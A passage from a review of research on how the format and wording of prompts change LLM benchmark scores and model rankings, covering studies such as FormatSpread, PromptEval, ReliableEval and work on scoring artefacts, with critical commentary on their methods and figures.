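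Each task's spread is the gap between the best and worst of 320 formats, so two formats picked at random would usually score closer together than the median spread suggests. With only 10 formats per task, the median spread over the open models was 7.5 points. The researchers estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Because comparing more formats can widen the spread, the 76-point gap in the paper's summary, which LLaMA-2-13B produced, is not the largest in the paper.

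The two columns aren't directly comparable because the researchers scored the models differently. For LLaMA-2-70B, they ranked the probabilities of the valid options. They couldn't get full probabilities from GPT-3.5, so they checked whether its text began with the right answer. In their other tests, the text check gave larger spreads than ranking, so it probably made GPT-3.5 look more sensitive, and scoring both models the same way might have widened the gap between them. Hua and colleagues argue that rigid scoring rules inflate such spreads in general. Another difference is that the researchers rounded LLaMA-2-70B's weights to 4 bits to save memory.

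Even with five worked examples instead of one, a quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 31.0 points on LLaMA-2-70B, and the largest spread was 84.1 points.

No format was best for every model. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B were compared, changing the format turned a lead of at least 2 points for one model into a lead of at least 2 points for the other 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so most were probably not noise. Separators and numbering styles had the most consistent effects within a task, while capitalization alone almost never predicted which formats would do well.

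Sclar and colleagues recommend that anyone comparing models report the range of scores across plausible formats. They accept a single format for someone building a product who has found one that works well enough. That seems right, provided the format stays fixed.

### The first-order account

A model's internal state still contains information about the prompt's format when the model begins its answer. Sclar and colleagues trained a small classifier on LLaMA-2-7B's internal state just before the model produced its first token, to identify which of ten formats the prompt had used. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on every task they analysed.

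Liu and Chu offer a mathematical account of how that trace can affect the output. They treat everything from a given layer onward as a function that takes the internal state, a list of n numbers, and returns the log probability of a particular next token y. Let A and B be the internal states for two prompts with the same meaning. A Taylor expansion estimates a function near a known point from its slope there. Keeping only the first-order term gives

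log p(y | B) − log p(y | A) ≈ g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

where d₁ is the first number in B minus the first number in A, and g₁ is the rate at which the log probability changes as that number changes, measured at A. The other terms work in the same way. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this sum can't exceed the length of the list g multiplied by the length of the list d. That product is the ceiling introduced earlier.

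An invented example with two-number vectors shows that the ceiling can be far above the actual effect. Suppose g is (0.5, −0.2). If d is (2, 5), the sum is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, and the change of format has no first-order effect. If d is (2, −5), the sum is 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0, which makes the token about seven times as probable. Both changes have the same ceiling, 2.9, because they have the same length, but their effects differ because the effect also depends on the direction of the change.

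Liu and Chu neglect the higher-order terms, which is valid only if A and B are close together. They justify this assumption on the grounds that the prompts have similar meanings. But the states end up about 70 apart in Llama 3.2 3B, so the approximation may be poor in the late layers, where the ceiling is highest. The true difference could therefore exceed the ceiling. Liu and Chu acknowledge that a linear approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

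Their comparison with image classifiers has another weakness. They scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They didn't do this for the language models, since a distance of 70 would then be impossible. Internal vectors in language models usually get longer from layer to layer, so some of the growth in distance may come from longer vectors rather than from vectors pointing in more different directions. This objection applies less to the ceiling, because the slopes tend to shrink as the vectors grow. Their experiment copying one prompt's state into the other's run doesn't rely on the approximation, and it is the better evidence that differences between the states cause differences in the output.

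Liu and Chu also compared how much different kinds of edits changed the internal state of Qwen1.5-4B. Typing errors changed it most, followed by formatting slips such as extra spaces, stray punctuation and changed capitals. Replacing words with synonyms changed it least. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenization, since a typing error can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces while a synonym leaves most tokens intact. This may partly explain why a missing colon can matter more than a new word, although they measured changes inside the model, not accuracy.

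Within each model family, models with a higher average ceiling also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Each family had only two or three models, so this is weak support. Liu and Chu also found that, in all but two models, the template explained more of the variation in the model's raw score for the next token than the question did. This variation need not change the model's answer, because a template that raises the raw scores of all the options equally leaves their ranking unchanged.

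### Calibration, voting and extra training

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) compared several remedies under the same conditions. It used 52 tasks chosen by FormatSpread's criteria, ten formats per task, and eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples.

Batch Calibration did best at reducing spread. It averages the log probability of each label over a batch of questions and subtracts that average before choosing an answer. If a format makes the model favour "yes" on every question, the average for "yes" rises, and the subtraction removes the preference. The method significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised accuracy on all eight. It needs no training and almost no extra computation, but it needs access to the probabilities.

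Batch Calibration's weakness is that it assumes the labels are about equally common. Seleznyov and colleagues made a version of each task in which 90% of the questions had the same correct label. If that label is "yes", the average score for "yes" is high because most of the correct answers are "yes", and subtracting that average turns some correct answers into wrong ones. On a measure suited to uneven labels, Batch Calibration had ranked above the ordinary prompt on the original tasks, but it ranked below it on these versions.

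Another method, Template Ensembles, averages the label probabilities over several formats. It reduced the spread significantly on four models but lowered accuracy, because one very bad format could distort the average.

Another method was to train the models on examples in many different formats using LoRA, a low-compute technique that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Accuracy rose far above that of the other methods, but the spread narrowed on only one model and widened on another. When the training questions came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below the baseline. The models had apparently learned the tasks better without learning to ignore the format. Adding a penalty for giving different outputs under different formats made both accuracy and spread worse than training on the varied formats alone.

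All eight models were more sensitive to formatting when they wrote the answer out than when the researchers ranked the options by probability. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 points with ranking.

Seleznyov and colleagues then tested two much stronger models on ten of the tasks. They replaced averaging with a majority vote because many providers don't reveal label probabilities. The model answers each question in several formats, and the most common answer becomes its final answer.

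| Average over ten tasks | Accuracy (%) | Spread (points) | Accuracy with voting (%) | Spread with voting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 16.1 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 19.0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 4.5 | 74.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 3.2 | 62.5 | 1.8 |

Voting reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but required several calls per question. A single bad format affects the result less with voting than with averaging, because it gets only one vote however confident the model is. Without voting, the spread on some individual tasks still reached 8 to 10 points.

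Some of the remaining spread may be run-to-run variation. If 5% of answers switched at random between right and wrong from one identical run to the next, the best and worst of ten runs on 1,000 questions would typically differ by about 1.5 points. This is close to the 1.8-point spread left for GPT-4.1 after voting.

The researchers take the results as a sign that larger models are more robust, but the stronger models were also trained differently from the small ones, so size may not be the only reason. Both stronger models date from the first half of 2025 and are well behind current models. Their small average spreads don't guarantee a small spread on a new task.

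### Training a model to ignore the form of the prompt

Sadrieh tried to build robustness into models more directly. His templates differ in wording and structure as well as layout, so the test is broader than FormatSpread's. He trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, with tasks and templates that weren't in the training data.

The method addresses a conflict that arises when a model learns from several templates at once. For each training example, every template produces a gradient, a list of the changes to the model's weights that would reduce its error. Standard training averages these gradients. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite directions on 57% of the weights, and averaging reduced the gradient's size by about a fifth.

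Sadrieh's Prompt-TIES resolves the conflict separately for each weight. It first sets the smallest fifth of each template's changes to zero. Suppose three templates then change a weight by +3, +2 and −4. Their sum is positive, so Prompt-TIES discards the −4 and averages the other two, which gives +2.5. The ordinary average would be about +0.3. A variant called Prompt-DARE drops a random fifth of the changes instead of the smallest fifth and enlarges the rest to compensate.

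Sadrieh measured the gain by calculating the variance of each question's score across templates, then averaging it over the questions that the model could answer under at least one template. The two methods roughly halved this average on the smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, to about 0.06. If answers were scored only as right or wrong, an even split between templates on 24% of these questions and agreement on the rest would give the same value. Accuracy fell somewhat on the Llama model, but on the Qwen model the two methods gave both the best accuracy and the lowest variance.

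The variance can fall even when training makes the model worse, because a question that the model sometimes got right and now always gets wrong drops out of the calculation. Sadrieh examined six unstable questions and found that Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template on four of them, but on one of those four the answer was always wrong. Such questions could account for some of the improvement on the Llama model, where accuracy fell.

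The advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh had trained these with LoRA and suggests that the weights LoRA adds don't line up in a way that allows merging one weight at a time. These larger models also varied less to begin with, and the best methods brought their variance below 0.03. Because size and training method changed together, the comparison can't show whether merging would work on a large model if all its weights were trained.

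Mixing all the templates at random during ordinary training gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models but didn't reliably reduce the variance. Seleznyov and colleagues had found much the same with their varied formats. A penalty for inconsistent outputs again gave disappointing results on most models. It made the Llama models' outputs more consistent across the templates used in training, but this didn't carry over to new templates and tasks.

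Merging gradients made answers to individual questions steadier, but it helped much less with templates that scored poorly across a whole dataset. Averaged over the training methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was 28.7 points on Llama 3.2 1B (57% of its average score) and 21.7 points on Llama 3.1 8B (34% of its average score).

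## Reworded instructions and the ranking of model families

FormatSpread changed the layout of a prompt but kept its words. People writing instructions for the same task usually choose different words too, yet most benchmarks test every model with one person's wording. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) showed that rewording an instruction often raises one model's score and lowers another's, so comparisons based on a single wording can mislead.

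The paper reports 6.5 million answers from 20 models across 39 tasks. Most of the evidence comes from 16 open models with at most 15 billion parameters. A smaller side test used four OpenAI models of the time.

### Making and checking the paraphrases

GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the paraphrases for 25 of the tasks. It rephrased the original instruction, wrote new instructions from its own description of the task, or wrote them from such a description over three separate requests with example inputs and outputs. For the other 14 tasks, the researchers used 7 to 12 instructions per task that people had written after the models were trained, so the models can't have memorised them.

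A member of the team read all of the roughly 5,000 automatic paraphrases and accepted 90% of those for LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises, and 84% for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. A second annotator checked a sample of 375, and both annotators accepted more than 85% of it. The researchers then tested each paraphrase on 100 questions per task, with 16 models on LMENTRY and the 11 largest on BIG-bench Hard. The total of 6.5 million answers seems to include those for rejected paraphrases, because the 4,395 accepted ones would give only about 5.9 million.

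The rejected paraphrases barely changed how the models ranked, so Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that testers can skip the manual check. Skipping it is reasonable for an average over 200 paraphrases, but riskier for a model's lowest score, which a single faulty paraphrase can determine.

### Two models that swap places

One LMENTRY task asks for a word that doesn't contain a given letter. Changing one verb in the instruction reversed the ranking of two models from the same family.

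| Accuracy (%) | "Write a word that excludes the letter…" | "Write a word that lacks the letter…" |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Large | 54 | 12 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 19 | 81 |

A tester using only "excludes" would conclude that the smaller model is much better at this task, while one using only "lacks" would conclude the opposite. All the accuracies listed for this task are multiples of 1/26, so each probably comes from 26 questions, one for each letter of the alphabet. The standard error is then up to 10 points, but the gaps of 35 and 69 points are too large to be mainly noise. Averaged over all the pairs of instructions that differed only by this verb, "lacks" also lowered Flan-T5 Large's accuracy by 28 points and raised Flan-T5 XL's by 46.

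The researchers used Kendall's W to measure how closely the model rankings agreed across all the paraphrases of a task. W is calculated from the sum of each model's ranks under the different instructions. If every instruction produces the same order, the sums are as far apart as possible and W is 1. If the orders are unrelated, the sums are nearly equal and W is close to 0. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.91 for human-written instructions, so the disagreement isn't limited to machine-written paraphrases.

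On 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, at least one pair of instructions ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. On one BIG-bench Hard task, T0pp came first of 11 models under one instruction and ninth under another. These are extreme cases, because the researchers picked the pair that agreed least from the more than 10,000 pairs that about 150 paraphrases form. Models with similar accuracy will also change places by chance when each score rests on 100 questions or fewer. W is a better guide because it covers every paraphrase, although noise lowers it too. Some of the disagreement may also come from the fixed rules used to mark the answers.

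The side test suggests that a benchmark's official instruction can overstate a model's performance. For the four OpenAI models, the original instructions scored above the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. The oldest model, davinci, scored 21 points higher with the originals on average. But the original instructions were rarely the best available. For text-davinci-002, replacing a comma with a colon in one paraphrase of a rhyming task's instruction raised accuracy from 8% to 85%.

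### Maximum, average and combined score

If one instruction isn't enough, a tester needs a way to summarise the results from many. Mizrahi and colleagues propose three measures, with accuracies written as numbers between 0 and 1. The maximum is the model's accuracy under its best paraphrase, and the average is its mean accuracy over all of them. The combined score discounts the maximum according to its distance from the average:

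saturation = 1 − (maximum − average)

combined score = saturation × maximum

The researchers recommend the maximum to someone building one application around a fixed template, who can search for the wording that suits the model. They advise confirming the chosen wording on new questions. They recommend the average to developers who publish a new model and want to show how well it performs with different wordings, and the combined score to someone choosing a single model for many tasks, for example for a general chatbot whose users see the prompts.

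Here are the measures for the invented framings A and B from the first section. Each framing's set of paraphrases is its original wording plus three rewordings.

| Invented scores | Maximum | Average | Saturation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing A | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.756 |
| Framing B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.802 |

A wins on the maximum and B wins on the other two. The combined score gives a sensible answer in this case, but it doesn't consistently favour the steadier option. Rearranging the formula shows why:

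combined score = average + (maximum − average) × (1 − maximum)

The added term is never negative, so the combined score can't fall below the average. A model that scores 0.50 under every wording gets a combined score of 0.50. A model with the same average and a best wording of 0.75 gets 0.56, so it ranks higher even though its results depend more on the wording. Someone who wants to avoid models that are sensitive to wording should look at the average and the spread separately.

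Model families compared differently on maximum scores than on average scores. On LMENTRY, LLaMA-based models had maximum scores similar to those of T5-based models, but lower averages because they failed almost completely under many paraphrases. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B shared the highest maximum, 74%, but averaged 17% and 15% respectively.

### Estimating the whole distribution from a few answers

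Testing 100 paraphrased templates on every question takes 100 times as much computation as an ordinary benchmark run. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes PromptEval, a method that reduces this by testing a small share of the combinations of template and question and predicting the results for the rest.

PromptEval borrows a model from educational testing, where examiners estimate both the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from incomplete results. Here the templates take the place of the students. In the simplest version, each template has a number θ for how well it works and each question has a number β for how hard it is. The predicted chance of a right answer is

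1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

If θ is 1, the chance is 73% on a question with β = 0 and 27% on a harder one with β = 2. The procedure has four steps:

1. The program chooses combinations to test so that every template and every question gets about the same number of trials.
2. It finds the values of θ and β that best fit the right and wrong answers. This is an ordinary logistic regression and takes seconds on a laptop.
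3. For each template, it keeps the observed results and fills in the predicted chances for the untested questions. Suppose a template has been tried on 5 of 100 questions with 4 right answers, and the average prediction for the other 95 is 70%. Its estimated accuracy is (4 + 66.5) / 100, or 70.5%.
4. It sorts the estimates for all the templates and reads off quantiles. The 5% quantile is the accuracy that only about 5% of templates fall below.

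On MMLU, the researchers accurately estimated the quantiles for 100 templates with 2% of the answers in the full grid, as many as two ordinary runs would need. They interpret the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as the low end for an inexperienced user. These interpretations depend on the pool of templates. For example, the 5% quantile describes inexperienced users only if the pool resembles what they write.

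The formula also assumes that a better template improves the odds on every question by the same factor. PromptEval can use extra information about the templates and questions to estimate θ and β, but it still only subtracts one from the other, so it can't represent a template that helps with some questions and hurts with others. Sadrieh found that such interactions are common, but they partly cancel out over a set of questions, which may be why PromptEval still estimates overall accuracy well. The method is less suitable for predicting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly under a particular template. Polo and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true distribution as the numbers of templates and questions grow, but the proof assumes that the formula is correct.

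### How many wordings are enough

PromptEval starts from a given pool of templates. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) instead treat the pool as a sample from all the prompts that preserve a task's meaning, and ask how large the sample has to be. They object that PromptEval is built for answers that are either right or wrong, so it suits free text poorly, although Polo and colleagues say it can also handle scores within a fixed range.

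They define a model's true performance on a benchmark as the mean and variance of its scores over all meaning-preserving prompts. Nobody can list all such prompts, so the tester draws n of them at random. The evaluation is reliable if the sample mean and sample variance each have a probability of less than δ of differing from the true value by more than ε. They suggest ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, so the sample mean should be within 1 accuracy point of the true mean at least 90% of the time.

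At this setting, the variance condition is so easy to meet that the definition depends almost entirely on the mean. The largest variance of any model tested was 0.0051, so even an estimate of zero would be within 0.01 of the true variance.

Lior and colleagues estimate the necessary n by running a reference model on 100 random prompts and treating its mean over all 100 as the truth. For each smaller n, they take subsets of that size, measure how far each subset's mean is from the full mean, and find the distance that 95% of the subsets stay within. Their estimate is the smallest n for which that distance is at most ε.

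If scores vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of s points, it takes roughly (1.645 × s)² prompts for their mean to fall within 1 point of the true mean 90% of the time. This gives 3 prompts for a standard deviation of 1 point, 25 for 3 points and 133 for 7 points. The recipe can never give more than 100, because a subset of all 100 prompts matches the full mean exactly, so its number will be too low for a model whose scores vary widely.

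### Five frontier models of early 2025

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on three benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The prompts for the two multiple-choice benchmarks varied along the same four dimensions as in DOVE. All prompts included five worked examples. Testing each model cost between $60 and $420.

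| Results over resampled prompts | Means of the five models (%) | Standard deviation, four steadier models (points) | Standard deviation, least steady model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 29–47 | 1.7–3.2 | 7.1 |
| SimpleQA | 27–47 | 1.0–1.7 | 7.0 |
| MMLU | 75–86 | 1.4 or less | 5.6 |

On each benchmark, one model's scores varied far more across prompts than the other models' scores did. That model appears to have been DeepSeek-V3 on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU, where it also had the lowest mean, and a different model on SimpleQA. A few prompts that fail badly while the others work normally could produce both a low mean and a high variance.

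Lior and colleagues conclude that there is often no clear winner and that a tester could pick a prompt to support a particular ranking. This is true of models with similar mean scores, but no ordinary rewording would close a gap of 20 points between two models whose scores vary by 1 or 2 points.

Wording explains only part of the variation. Lior and colleagues explain in an appendix that each resampling on SimpleQA also used a different 1,000 of the roughly 4,000 questions. At 40% accuracy, the change of questions alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the wording may have hardly affected the four steadier models. GPT-4o also ran at temperature 1, which adds run-to-run variation, while the other models ran at 0 to 0.3.

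The number of prompts needed differed between benchmarks and between models. Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many as the larger Llama 3.3 70B, so a tester could save compute by using the small model to choose the number of prompts for the large one. This may not work across model families. The model with the highest variance on each benchmark had at least five times the variance of the next highest, so it would need about five times as many prompts.

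### Synonyms and rearranged sentences

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of rewriting the questions themselves, both carried out by Llama 3.3 70B. One replaced words with synonyms. The other kept the words as far as possible and changed the grammar, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one. A parser first identified which changes each sentence allowed.

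The study tested 23 models on MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA. In SQuAD, the model has to find the answer in a passage. In AMEGA, it writes answers about clinical cases, and a judge model marks them against medical guidelines.

| Averages over 23 models | MMLU (accuracy) | SQuAD (F1, a measure of word overlap) | AMEGA (score out of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with synonyms | 7.72 | 3.38 | 1.25 |
| Loss with changed grammar | 1.64 | 2.72 | 0.54 |
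| Kendall's tau with the original ranking, synonyms | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Kendall's tau with the original ranking, changed grammar | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Synonyms caused the largest loss, almost 8 points on MMLU, but the ranking was among the most stable because most models lost a similar amount. A tau of 0.98 means that only two or three of the 253 pairs of models changed order, while a tau of 0.87 means that about 16 did. On SQuAD, 19 models originally scored between 85 and 95, so small differences in loss were enough to reorder them. GPT-4.1 nano fell from 8th to 12th place with synonyms, and GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th with changed grammar.

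Kostić and colleagues take the larger effect of synonyms as evidence that models depend more on surface vocabulary than on an understanding of grammar, but their own example casts some doubt on this. The original question asks which approach expresses an idea of the psychologist Abraham Maslow, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The rewritten version offers "Ladder of necessities", alongside "Equilibrium regulation" and "Anticipation-benefit". These phrases are no longer the names of the theories, and a psychology student might hesitate too. Llama didn't keep the technical terms here, although the prompt told it to, and the paper reports no human check of the rewritten questions. Part of the loss on MMLU may therefore come from questions that became harder or unclear, and part may come from models having memorised the original wording, which has been public since 2020.

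### Three wordings and no stable order

The synonym test left most of the MMLU ranking intact. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, found much less stability on a different kind of task. They studied what a model does when a tool, such as a database lookup, contradicts the model's answer from memory. One question was who played Colonel Potter in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*. Without the tool, a model correctly answered Harry Morgan. When the tool returned the name of another actor from the series, the model repeated that name.

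The benchmark has 542 such questions. Each comes with three wordings of the surrounding instructions, while the question, the correct answer and the tool's output stay the same. The main measure is retention, the share of cases in which a model keeps its correct answer after the tool returns a wrong one. Averaged over the wordings, retention was between 6.5% and 17.1% for four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

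Each model's retention changed by 7 to 15 points between wordings, at least as much as most of the differences between models. Qwen2.5 7B had the highest retention of the four models under the standard wording and the lowest under one of the paraphrases, so no ranking held under all three wordings. When a model's own answer and the tool's answer were both wrong, the rate at which the model repeated the tool's answer varied by 11 to 18 points.

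The new wordings also applied to the request for an answer from memory, so a model could answer a question correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. Because retention counts only questions that the model first got right, it was measured on a somewhat different set of questions for each wording. Some of the reversal may reflect that difference, so the result doesn't show that the wording changed the models' reliance on the tool by 15 points. The distinction matters little to a user, because a new wording would change both steps in practice too.

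### Are larger models steadier?

Many researchers expect larger models to be less sensitive to wording. *ProSA*, by Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), is an early source for this claim. It tested eight open models with 12 prompts per question, and scored each question by the share of prompt pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. If 9 of the 12 prompts give a right answer, that is 27 of 66 pairs, or 0.41. A model's sensitivity is its average score over all questions, and the researchers call a value below 0.1 robust.

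The results on model size are mixed, although the paper's summary states that larger models are more robust. Llama 3 70B was the steadiest model, followed by two small ones, Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 7B. Three Qwen1.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters had similar sensitivity, and size helped them only when the prompt contained worked examples. Zhuo and colleagues also found that models were steadier when they were more confident in the correct answer. This could explain why size helps in some cases, since larger models are confident in the correct answer more often.

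Other groups made repeated testing part of the benchmark. RobustAlpacaEval (2024) measures a model's worst result across equivalent versions of the same request, and NVIDIA's SCORE (2025) runs the same benchmarks under several set-ups.

Surprisingly, Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when synonyms were substituted. The correlation between the logarithm of model size and the loss was 0.84. Larger models lost less on SQuAD and AMEGA, where the correlations were −0.47 and −0.67.

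The MMLU result largely reflects how far each model originally scored above chance. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it could hardly do worse on the reworded ones, and it lost 0.9 points. If a synonym makes a question unclear, only a model that could answer the original loses a point. A fairer comparison would divide each model's loss by the number of points it originally scored above 25%.

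| Model on MMLU | Original accuracy (%) | Loss with synonyms (points) | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 81.4 | 9.6 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1 | 9.7 | 16% |

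By this measure, the larger model is somewhat steadier in the Llama and Qwen families, and the other two families show little difference. Qin and colleagues also found larger models less sensitive, and ReliableEval's comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.3 70B is consistent with this. Size seems to help a little in several families, but it doesn't predict which of two models from different families will be steadier.

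### Are newer models steadier?

The same data allow a small test of whether newer models are more robust. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini had almost the same accuracy on the original MMLU questions. The two nano models were also close to each other, so neither generation had much more accuracy to lose from rewording.

| Loss with synonyms | MMLU (points) | SQuAD (exact matches, points) | AMEGA (out of 50) |
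|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7.8 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 10.2 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.3 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.3 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

The newer models lost more on MMLU and AMEGA and less on SQuAD. These results don't support the idea that each generation is steadier than the last, though two pairs from one company aren't enough to settle the question.

Varlamov and colleagues add one larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which kept its correct answers 21% of the time, more often than the smaller models. But it was worse at declining to answer when the tool reported an error. These figures are averages over the three wordings, so they don't show whether changes in wording affected the larger model less.

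The evidence covers some families much better than others. The table lists the most recent versions in the three newest studies.

| Family | Most recent versions tested | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5 mini and nano | Kostić and colleagues |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | Kostić and colleagues |
| Claude | 3.7 Sonnet | Lior and colleagues |
| Grok | Grok-3 | Lior and colleagues |
| DeepSeek | V3 | Lior and colleagues |
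| Qwen | Qwen3, up to 235B | Kostić and colleagues |
| Llama | 3.3 70B | all three |

None of the three tested the full-size GPT-5 or its successors, Claude 4 or later, Grok 4, Gemini 3 or DeepSeek V4. No study put Claude, Grok or DeepSeek through the same rewordings as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, so the table can't be used to rank the families by how steady their answers are. Mikaelson and colleagues tested newer Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini models with reworded prompts, but only on one gamble.

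## Sensitivity that comes from scoring or from tool use

Sclar et al. and Mizrahi et al. marked answers by fixed rules, so a model could lose points under a new wording without making more mistakes. For example, if a reworded prompt leads a model to write "I would choose the second option" instead of "B", a program that looks for a letter will mark the new reply wrong. Hua et al. argue that such scoring errors account for much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported.

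Better scoring can't help if the wording changes what the model does before it answers. This can happen when a model has tools, programs it can call to compute or look up information. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that some models called a tool under one wording and skipped it under another, which changed how they compared with other models.

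### How fixed rules mark right answers wrong

Option-letter scoring takes the most probable option letter as the model's answer, which works if the model is about to write a letter. Suppose the model is about to write "The answer is B", and gives "The" a probability of 97%, A 0.02% and B 0.01%. The scoring program records A, although the model would have written B. If the program also rescales the letters' probabilities to add up to 1, A gets 67% and looks like a fairly confident choice.

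Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. They quoted a multiple-choice question in the prompt and asked the model how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with five numbers to choose from. Qwen3 4B usually began by answering the quoted question. In one example, it gave the letter A a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. The scoring program still produced a forecast from those five probabilities. On average over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts predicted the reader's success no better than chance. They became somewhat better than chance when the researchers began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number had to come next.

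*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's most probable first letter with the answer it went on to write. For Llama 2 7B, the two differed on 51.4% of MMLU questions, and accuracy was 41.0% by the written answers and 34.9% by the letters. For a Mistral model of similar size, they differed on 10.2% of the questions and accuracy was almost the same. The letter probabilities were also more sensitive to the prompt. When a format example ending in "Answer: C" was added to survey questions, the letter method picked C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the written answers were more evenly spread. These are old models, but the scoring method is still common.

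A text-matching program may fail to find the answer in a reply, or it may find the answer but not recognise it as correct. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured both failures for 36 open models on 15 tasks. They asked the models to end with "Final answer:" and compared the program's marks with those of a judge model, which agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time.

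| Points lost to text matching | Total | Answer not found | Answer found but not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, questions about a passage | 28.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 |

Gemma 3 27B lost nothing on multiple choice, so the marking rule favoured it over Qwen3 32B, which fell almost 18 places in the ranking. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, reports human marks for the same two models on MMLU. Under text matching, Gemma scored 80% and Qwen 79%, but human markers gave Qwen 85% and Gemma 80%. Neither comparison changed the prompt's wording, so the marking rule alone was enough to reorder the models.

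If the wording does change, the two problems combine. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) asked four models for answers in five output formats. One prompt asked for a bare JSON object (structured text that software can read) and ruled out markdown, a common way of formatting text. Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with a markdown code marker anyway. The program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Mehta also capped replies at 24 tokens, which may have cut some off before the answer. Averaged over seven tasks, Phi-4's accuracy differed by 76 points between its best and worst formats, while Qwen 2.5 72B's differed by 2.4. Phi-4's low score is weak evidence about its knowledge, but it would matter to a company whose software has to read the JSON.

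### Twelve templates, marked in two ways

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, three of them multiple choice. They used GPT-4o to paraphrase the original prompts into templates. The multiple-choice benchmarks shared one set of 12 templates, and each of the other benchmarks had its own 12. The models always chose the most probable next token.

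For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers scored the four open models once by the probabilities the models assigned to the options and once with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and marked whether the reply matched the correct answer.

The difference was largest for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When answers were scored by option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the judge scored them, the standard deviation was 0.005.

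Twelve evenly spaced scores between 0.25 and 0.90 would have a standard deviation of only about 0.20, so many of Gemma's scores must have been near one end or the other. The lower end is the score expected from random guessing among four options. The templates may explain the low scores. Five of them ask for a reply that starts with words such as "I have chosen option" or "The answer is", so a model that follows this instruction would not be expected to give an option letter a high probability at the start of its reply. Another four label the options with numbers. Under option-probability scoring, switching from letters to numbers was enough to reverse the ranking of all four open models.

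The researchers also ranked the models under each template and calculated Spearman's rho for every pair of templates. The table gives the averages.

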